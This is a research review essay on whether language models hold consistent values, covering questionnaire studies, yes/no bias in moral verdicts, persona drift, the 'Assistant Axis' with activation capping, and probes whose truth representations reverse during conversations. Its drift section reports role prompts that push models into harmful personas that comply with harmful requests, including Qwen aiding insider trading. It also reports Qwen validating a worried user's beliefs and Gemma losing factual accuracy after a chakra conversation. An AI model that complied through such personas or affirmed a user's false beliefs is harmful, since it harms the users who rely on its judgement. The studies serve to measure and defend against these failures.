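Psychologists have found that people's values form a rough circle. Someone who cares a lot about independence usually also likes novelty and puts less weight on conformity, which lies on the opposite side. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether models' answers have this structure. They gave six models, including GPT-4, a questionnaire with all 57 items in one session, and repeated it 300 times for each of several prompts. They then mapped the values, placing those that rose and fell together close to one another, and scored how far this map differed from the map for over 50,000 people, with 0 meaning an exact match.

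With the plain questionnaire, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, a poor match. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.23, a much closer match. The model then rated neighbouring values high and opposite ones low, although the prompt mentioned neither.

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. The better evidence for this is that, on the plain questionnaire, some models gave different answers to items about the same value. The map alone does not support the conclusion, because even a coherent person interviewed 300 times would give nearly the same answers each time, and the small variation in them would not form the human circle.

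The models are now old, but the result with the one-value prompt is still informative. It suggests that the networks had learned which values belong together in a person and could infer the rest of a persona from a single value, much as Andreas's network inferred an author from the first few propositions. So the corpus can teach a network many coherent sets of values without making it settle on one.

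### Approving and opposing the same act

A model can rank values differently in an essay and a questionnaire without contradicting itself. It does contradict itself if it says that it both approves of the nurse's lie and opposes it, or if it denies both after being told to take a side. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models often gave the same answer to opposite versions of a question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

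Such answers may result from the word "no", from its position on the page, or from the verdict itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. For each dilemma, let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses an act when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("Do you approve?"), and let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the act when "no" is the endorsing answer ("Do you oppose?"). Then

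stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that firmly condemns the act answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Its p₊ and p₋ are both 0, so its stance is −1 and its bias is 0. A model that answers "no" to both questions has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a bias of −0.91, so on average it answered "no" to each question at least 91% of the time. Huang reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no" and found that −0.70 of this bias came from the word and −0.21 from its position. When the options had neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear preference for affirmative or negative verdicts, so its contradictions were almost entirely an artefact of the yes/no format.

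GPT-5.6-Luna had a different bias. With neutral labels, it favoured whichever verdict was affirmative, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. A simple test would have missed this, because its bias on the ordinary questions was close to zero. Every model had at least one such bias in every configuration tested, although Claude Opus 5's were all small with maximum reasoning.

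Despite these biases, the models had fairly steady opinions. Huang also had them rate how acceptable each act was, using different scales and wordings, and their stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings had a median correlation of 0.87 with decisions that the models stated in free text and a separate model recorded. A contradiction between two yes-or-no answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has no view.

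Models can also contradict themselves when a sentence is negated. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with sentences such as "He should rob the store", about a man who can't afford surgery for his daughter, and with the same sentences using "should not". Across 14 dilemmas, four small models agreed with the "should" version 24% of the time but disagreed with the "should not" version 77% of the time. In the robbery case, the corresponding figures for models from US companies were 40% and 98%.

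Someone could consistently reject both sentences by holding that the man may rob the store but doesn't have to. But two people who read 198 of the responses found only one that took this position. They also found that the reasoning contradicted the stated decision in 13% of responses, and in 32% of those from the small models. The response format required a decision before any reasoning. Some models that disagreed with "He should not rob the store" then explained why robbery is wrong, so they had probably objected to the robbery rather than to the sentence. Random sampling does not explain the effect, since the effect did not shrink when the models always gave their most probable answer. Reasoning first did help, as the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to the phrasing as the non-reasoning version.

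### Asserting something and denying belief in it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. People who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. An assistant would make the same mistake if it said that the nurse's lie was wrong and added that it did not believe so.

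*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise the fault by asking them whether such sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin said them. Overall, the models accepted Robin's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half of a sentence aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned first and by 40 in models that did not.

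This matters for the vlog scripts because writing a line for a user resembles reading from a worksheet. An assistant can write "Peru has better vibes than France" in a script and then tell the user that it has no opinion about either country without contradicting itself.

The models' understanding of the paradox seems to come partly from existing discussions of it. Zheng and colleagues separately asked the models which sentences Robin might say in various situations, and the answers often did not match how the same models interpreted her. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of working out what the speaker must believe. They did not test whether models say such things when speaking for themselves. A model could know the rule and still break it, as the mismatched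 decisions and reasons in the robbery case suggest.

### What a contradictory corpus would predict

Of the three causes of variation, dependence on context is the one that a corpus full of disagreement most clearly predicts. If vloggers, journalists and pupils express different values, a network that predicts text well has to learn which values go with which kind of writing. The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found fit this, and comparisons involving Reddit produced 39% larger changes in rank than the others. They suspect that pretraining is responsible, because the effect appeared in models from three countries and with different designs. However, all five models had been through post-training, which could have taught them to adapt to the task. Trhlik and colleagues also did not test the more specific prediction that each shift matches how the writers of that kind of text differ from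 other writers.

Disagreement in the corpus also predicts noise in a model's answers, at least on disputed questions. The ideal network from the first section calls the nurse's lie wrong with probability 2/3 in a fresh context. If it is asked in one conversation whether the lie is wrong and in another whether it is acceptable, its answers conflict with probability 4/9. This variation accurately reflects the division in the corpus, though it looks random. The noise should be greater on questions about abortion than on questions about murder, and it should disappear if the network always gives its most probable answer.

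The yes-no bias produces the most blatant self-contradictions in these studies, but a contradictory corpus explains them least well, because the ideal network doesn't have the bias. That network approves of the lie with probability 1/3 whether "yes" or "no" is the approving answer, so p₊ and p₋ are equal and the bias is zero. Writers who disagree about the lie do not change their minds when a survey prints "no" before "yes". According to 404 Media, Cheung pointed out that the bias has not been found in people, and the researchers suspect that developers' fine-tuning introduces or amplifies it. A model trained on writers who agreed about everything might show it just as strongly.

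None of these studies varied the corpus, so they can't confirm any of these predictions. To test them, researchers could train one network on essays and vlogs that express the same values, and another on essays and vlogs that express opposite values. They could then give both networks the same post-training and present them with the same choices in each setting. If the first network's choices shifted as much as the second's, disagreement in the corpus would not be the cause of the shift.

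## Whether values and personas last through a conversation

The values a model expresses can also change within a single conversation, even though its parameters stay the same. Before each reply, the network receives the whole conversation so far and infers from it what kind of character is speaking. Every new message, including the model's own replies, adds to that evidence.

The ideal network from the first section works this way. Whether it calls the nurse's lie wrong depends on the opinions it has already stated, because those opinions narrow down who is speaking. It drew them at random, so its judgment can change without anyone giving it a reason.

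Researchers use "drift" for changes in the default Assistant, in a persona or value that someone has told the model to adopt, and in the model's judgements about the topic under discussion. Their results look contradictory until we separate these three uses.

### Moving away from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the internal activity of three open-weight models to measure how much the current character resembles the Assistant. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the network's internal activity over the answers in which the model had taken on the role. The main difference between these averages ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant lay almost at the professional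 end. They defined the axis as the average for the Assistant minus the average for all the roles.

Pushing a model's activity along this axis changes who it claims to be. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

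To see whether ordinary conversation has a similar effect, they had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed within the Assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but it barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the previous position, although the user's messages themselves depend on how the conversation has gone. If so, a model that has drifted away from the Assistant persona can return to it. In one conversation, Qwen played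 a broker who helped with insider trading and answered a series of unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's activity returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

A model's distance from the Assistant also affects its behavior. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

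They then tried to limit the movement with a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity extends along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 10, the rule leaves activity that extends to 12 unchanged but adds 3 in the direction of the Assistant to activity that extends only to 7. Capping activity at several layers of two models cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The prompts were designed to make a model adopt a harmful persona. They worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter would still succeed with capping.

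The axis measures how Assistant-like a character is, not what it values, so two consultants could have the same position on it and still disagree about the nurse's lie.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how models reply after real programming sessions, the longest of which ran to thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and compared its reply with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, replies after the session were less typical of the Assistant by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was already present at the earliest points and did not grow as the session went on. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly changed.

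This was probably not a change in values. In a typical case, a model that normally says it has no preferences names Python as its favourite programming language after a long session. The scale counts this as drift because it treats disclaiming preferences as proper behaviour for an Assistant, but the model may have favoured Python all along. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which model judged the replies, and in the larger study five judges disagreed even about its average direction.

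### Judgements that reverse during a conversation

A model's internal representation of what is true can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model's next replies were false. After this, the probe classified false answers as true. A similar probe for ethics also reversed.

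These probes may have learned only to detect which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on examples from both ordinary contexts and opposite day, so that it had to work in both. They used it while replaying two conversations to the model, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

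They scored the result with a margin, which adds up, over all questions, the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. A negative margin means that the network represents the false answers as the more factual ones. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic under discussion, it became negative. The model's accuracy changed in much the same way:

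| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because some of the answers counted as correct on consciousness deny that the model has experiences, and some philosophers would dispute that denial.

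Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. The survival of general facts doesn't settle the question, since someone who changed her beliefs about chakras would still believe that sound can't travel through a vacuum. A scripted debate is better evidence. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the internal representation flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A persuaded person would not change her mind every time the other speaker had a turn. The effect was also much weaker after science fiction stories, in which the model was plainly an author and not a character.

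However, the role seems to change more than the model's wording. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, a model that went along with a false fact in its prompt still showed internal signs that the fact was false. Gemma's representation of truth, by contrast, reversed along with its answers, even though the probe's training had included cases in which the model gave false answers on request.

If beliefs belong to characters, one character has replaced another and neither has changed its beliefs. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) draws a related distinction between a persona that the conversation still represents and the one that the model is enacting. For a user, the difference is how easily the model returns to its earlier judgement. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its claims about chakras, its representations moved partway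 back.

These results are only indirect evidence about values. Of the two probes, only the factuality probe went through the stricter training, and the ethics probe may have detected just the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues also tested few conversations and did not establish whether the representations they measured cause the model's answers.

### Instructed values that fade

Developers and users often tell a model to adopt a persona at the start of a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early result from 2024 in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its instructed personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one likely cause is that the network attends less to the instruction as more text follows it, so the model eventually returns to its default behaviour.

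Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how long an instruction keeps affecting a model's answers in *VALUEFLOW*. They told Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to answer as a person who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of people close to them. The models then answered 100 questions in one conversation without a reminder. Both attitudes gradually faded towards neutral, and the rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster. The researchers repeated each condition 50 times with the questions in a new order, so the fading can't be due to easier or harder questions coming late. However, they report no run without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the models would have answered neutrally anyway.

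The user can speed up or resist this process. In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user and an assistant discussed dilemmas for ten turns, such as whether to follow one's own wishes or social expectations. The researchers steered each side toward a value, using written instructions or direct changes to the network's activity, and used a probe to estimate which value the assistant was expressing. When the two sides promoted opposite values, the one that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the assistant was promoting it.

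Averages over a whole conversation can hide how briefly a value lasts. In one condition, the assistant had written instructions to promote independence while the user promoted security. A score above 0 meant that independence was stronger than security. Qwen's score started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The larger Llama model's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while the smaller one's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

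Qwen's fall is too sudden to look like gradual forgetting. The researchers wrote the user's first message and a simulated user took over from the second turn, so Qwen may have been responding to the simulated user's arguments. Another case is harder to explain by user pressure. Liscio and colleagues told both the smaller Llama model and its user to favour power over universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it favoured universalism again, as it had before any instruction. However, the probe was only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its readings of these conversations against human judgement.

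### Personas that hardly drift

A study of simulated societies seems to point the other way. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey and assigned each a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Each persona took part in an average of six conversations on subjects such as the retirement age, and a separate model classified the values it expressed. On the strict measure, which requires a clear leaning in the assigned direction, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas drifted, compared with 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% for a small Gemma model.

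But drift here means a change from the values a persona expressed in its first two conversations, and most personas did not express their assigned values even then. On the strict measure, only 44.2% of GPT-4o's personas did. A persona that never followed its instructions would count as stable.

The design also makes drift harder to detect. Atif and colleagues compared a persona's first two conversations with its entire history, which includes those two. Before each new conversation, the program also gave the model a summary of the persona's earlier discussions and how they had affected its values, which may have worked as a reminder. The models in Kim and colleagues' test received their instruction only once, before answering 100 questions.

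The early failures fit the idea that a network infers a character from everything in its context. Telling a persona to be persuasive raised its odds of failing to express its assigned values three- to fivefold. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, religion and country raised GPT-4o's success rate to 71%. The stated values may have competed with the model's associations with the rest of the description.

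### Drift that settles

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift normally settles at a stable level and need not keep growing. At each turn t, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Their measure, Dₜ, is 0 if the probabilities match and increases as they diverge. They describe its course with the equation

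Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any reminder. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line, so that the average change in one turn is a + bD. Divergence stops changing on average when this is zero, which happens at D* = −a/b.

For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the estimates are a = 15.507 and b = −1.049, so D* is about 14.8. Suppose the divergence starts at 5. The expected change is 15.507 − 1.049 × 5 = 10.26, which brings the divergence to 15.26. The next expected change is 15.507 − 1.049 × 15.26 = −0.50, which brings it to 14.76. After that it stays close to 14.8.

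With b this close to −1, the expected divergence at the next turn is 15.507 − 0.049D, which hardly depends on the current divergence, D. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but divergence that varied at random around a fixed average, with no such force, would also give a b of about −1. The equation fits less well for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, where b is −2.444. That value would make the distance from D* grow by 44% each turn while switching sides, so the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling at a stable level.

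These estimates come from conversations of only eight turns, but they suggest that divergence doesn't necessarily accumulate over a short exchange. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. Reminders also helped in a second set of tests, with simulated shop and airline customers, where restating the goal twice reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

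None of these experiments measured values. The eight-turn task tested whether the model would keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style. A model's values could also change a great deal without changing its distance from GPT-4.1.

### Which kinds of drift count against coherent values

An instructed value can both fade and settle, since it can fade to neutral and stay there. Where a model settles is therefore the important question, and the answer depends on what is drifting.

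Models instructed to adopt a persona seem to drift back to their usual leanings. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to simulate a Traditionalist for 100 questions, but it is weak evidence against coherent values, just as an actor who slips out of a part has not lost her own values. If anything, the Llama model's return to universalism, after it was instructed to favour power and while talking to a user who also favoured it, suggests a preference that the instruction hid for a few turns.

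Movement away from the Assistant is more serious, because developers vouch for the Assistant's values but not for those of whatever character replaces it. Some change is legitimate by the criterion in the second section. A user's distress is morally relevant and can justify a gentler reply, but not the one Qwen gave a user whose family was worried about the user's beliefs: "You're not losing touch with reality." Concern for the user's welfare would call for a more cautious reply, but Qwen's was less cautious.

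The clearest failure of stability over time is when a model reverses its judgements about the topic under discussion. The chakra conversation gave Gemma no evidence that chakras have spiritual power, yet its accuracy on the subject fell from 77.8% to 0%. It is still unclear whether moral judgements are as fragile, because none of these studies compared conversations that give a model a relevant reason with conversations that only apply pressure. The second section's two cases would allow that comparison. In one, the user repeats that the nurse's lie was fine, and in the other, the user mentions that the dying man saw through it. Asking the model again after an unrelated coding request would show whether any change in its judgement lasted once the conversation had moved on.
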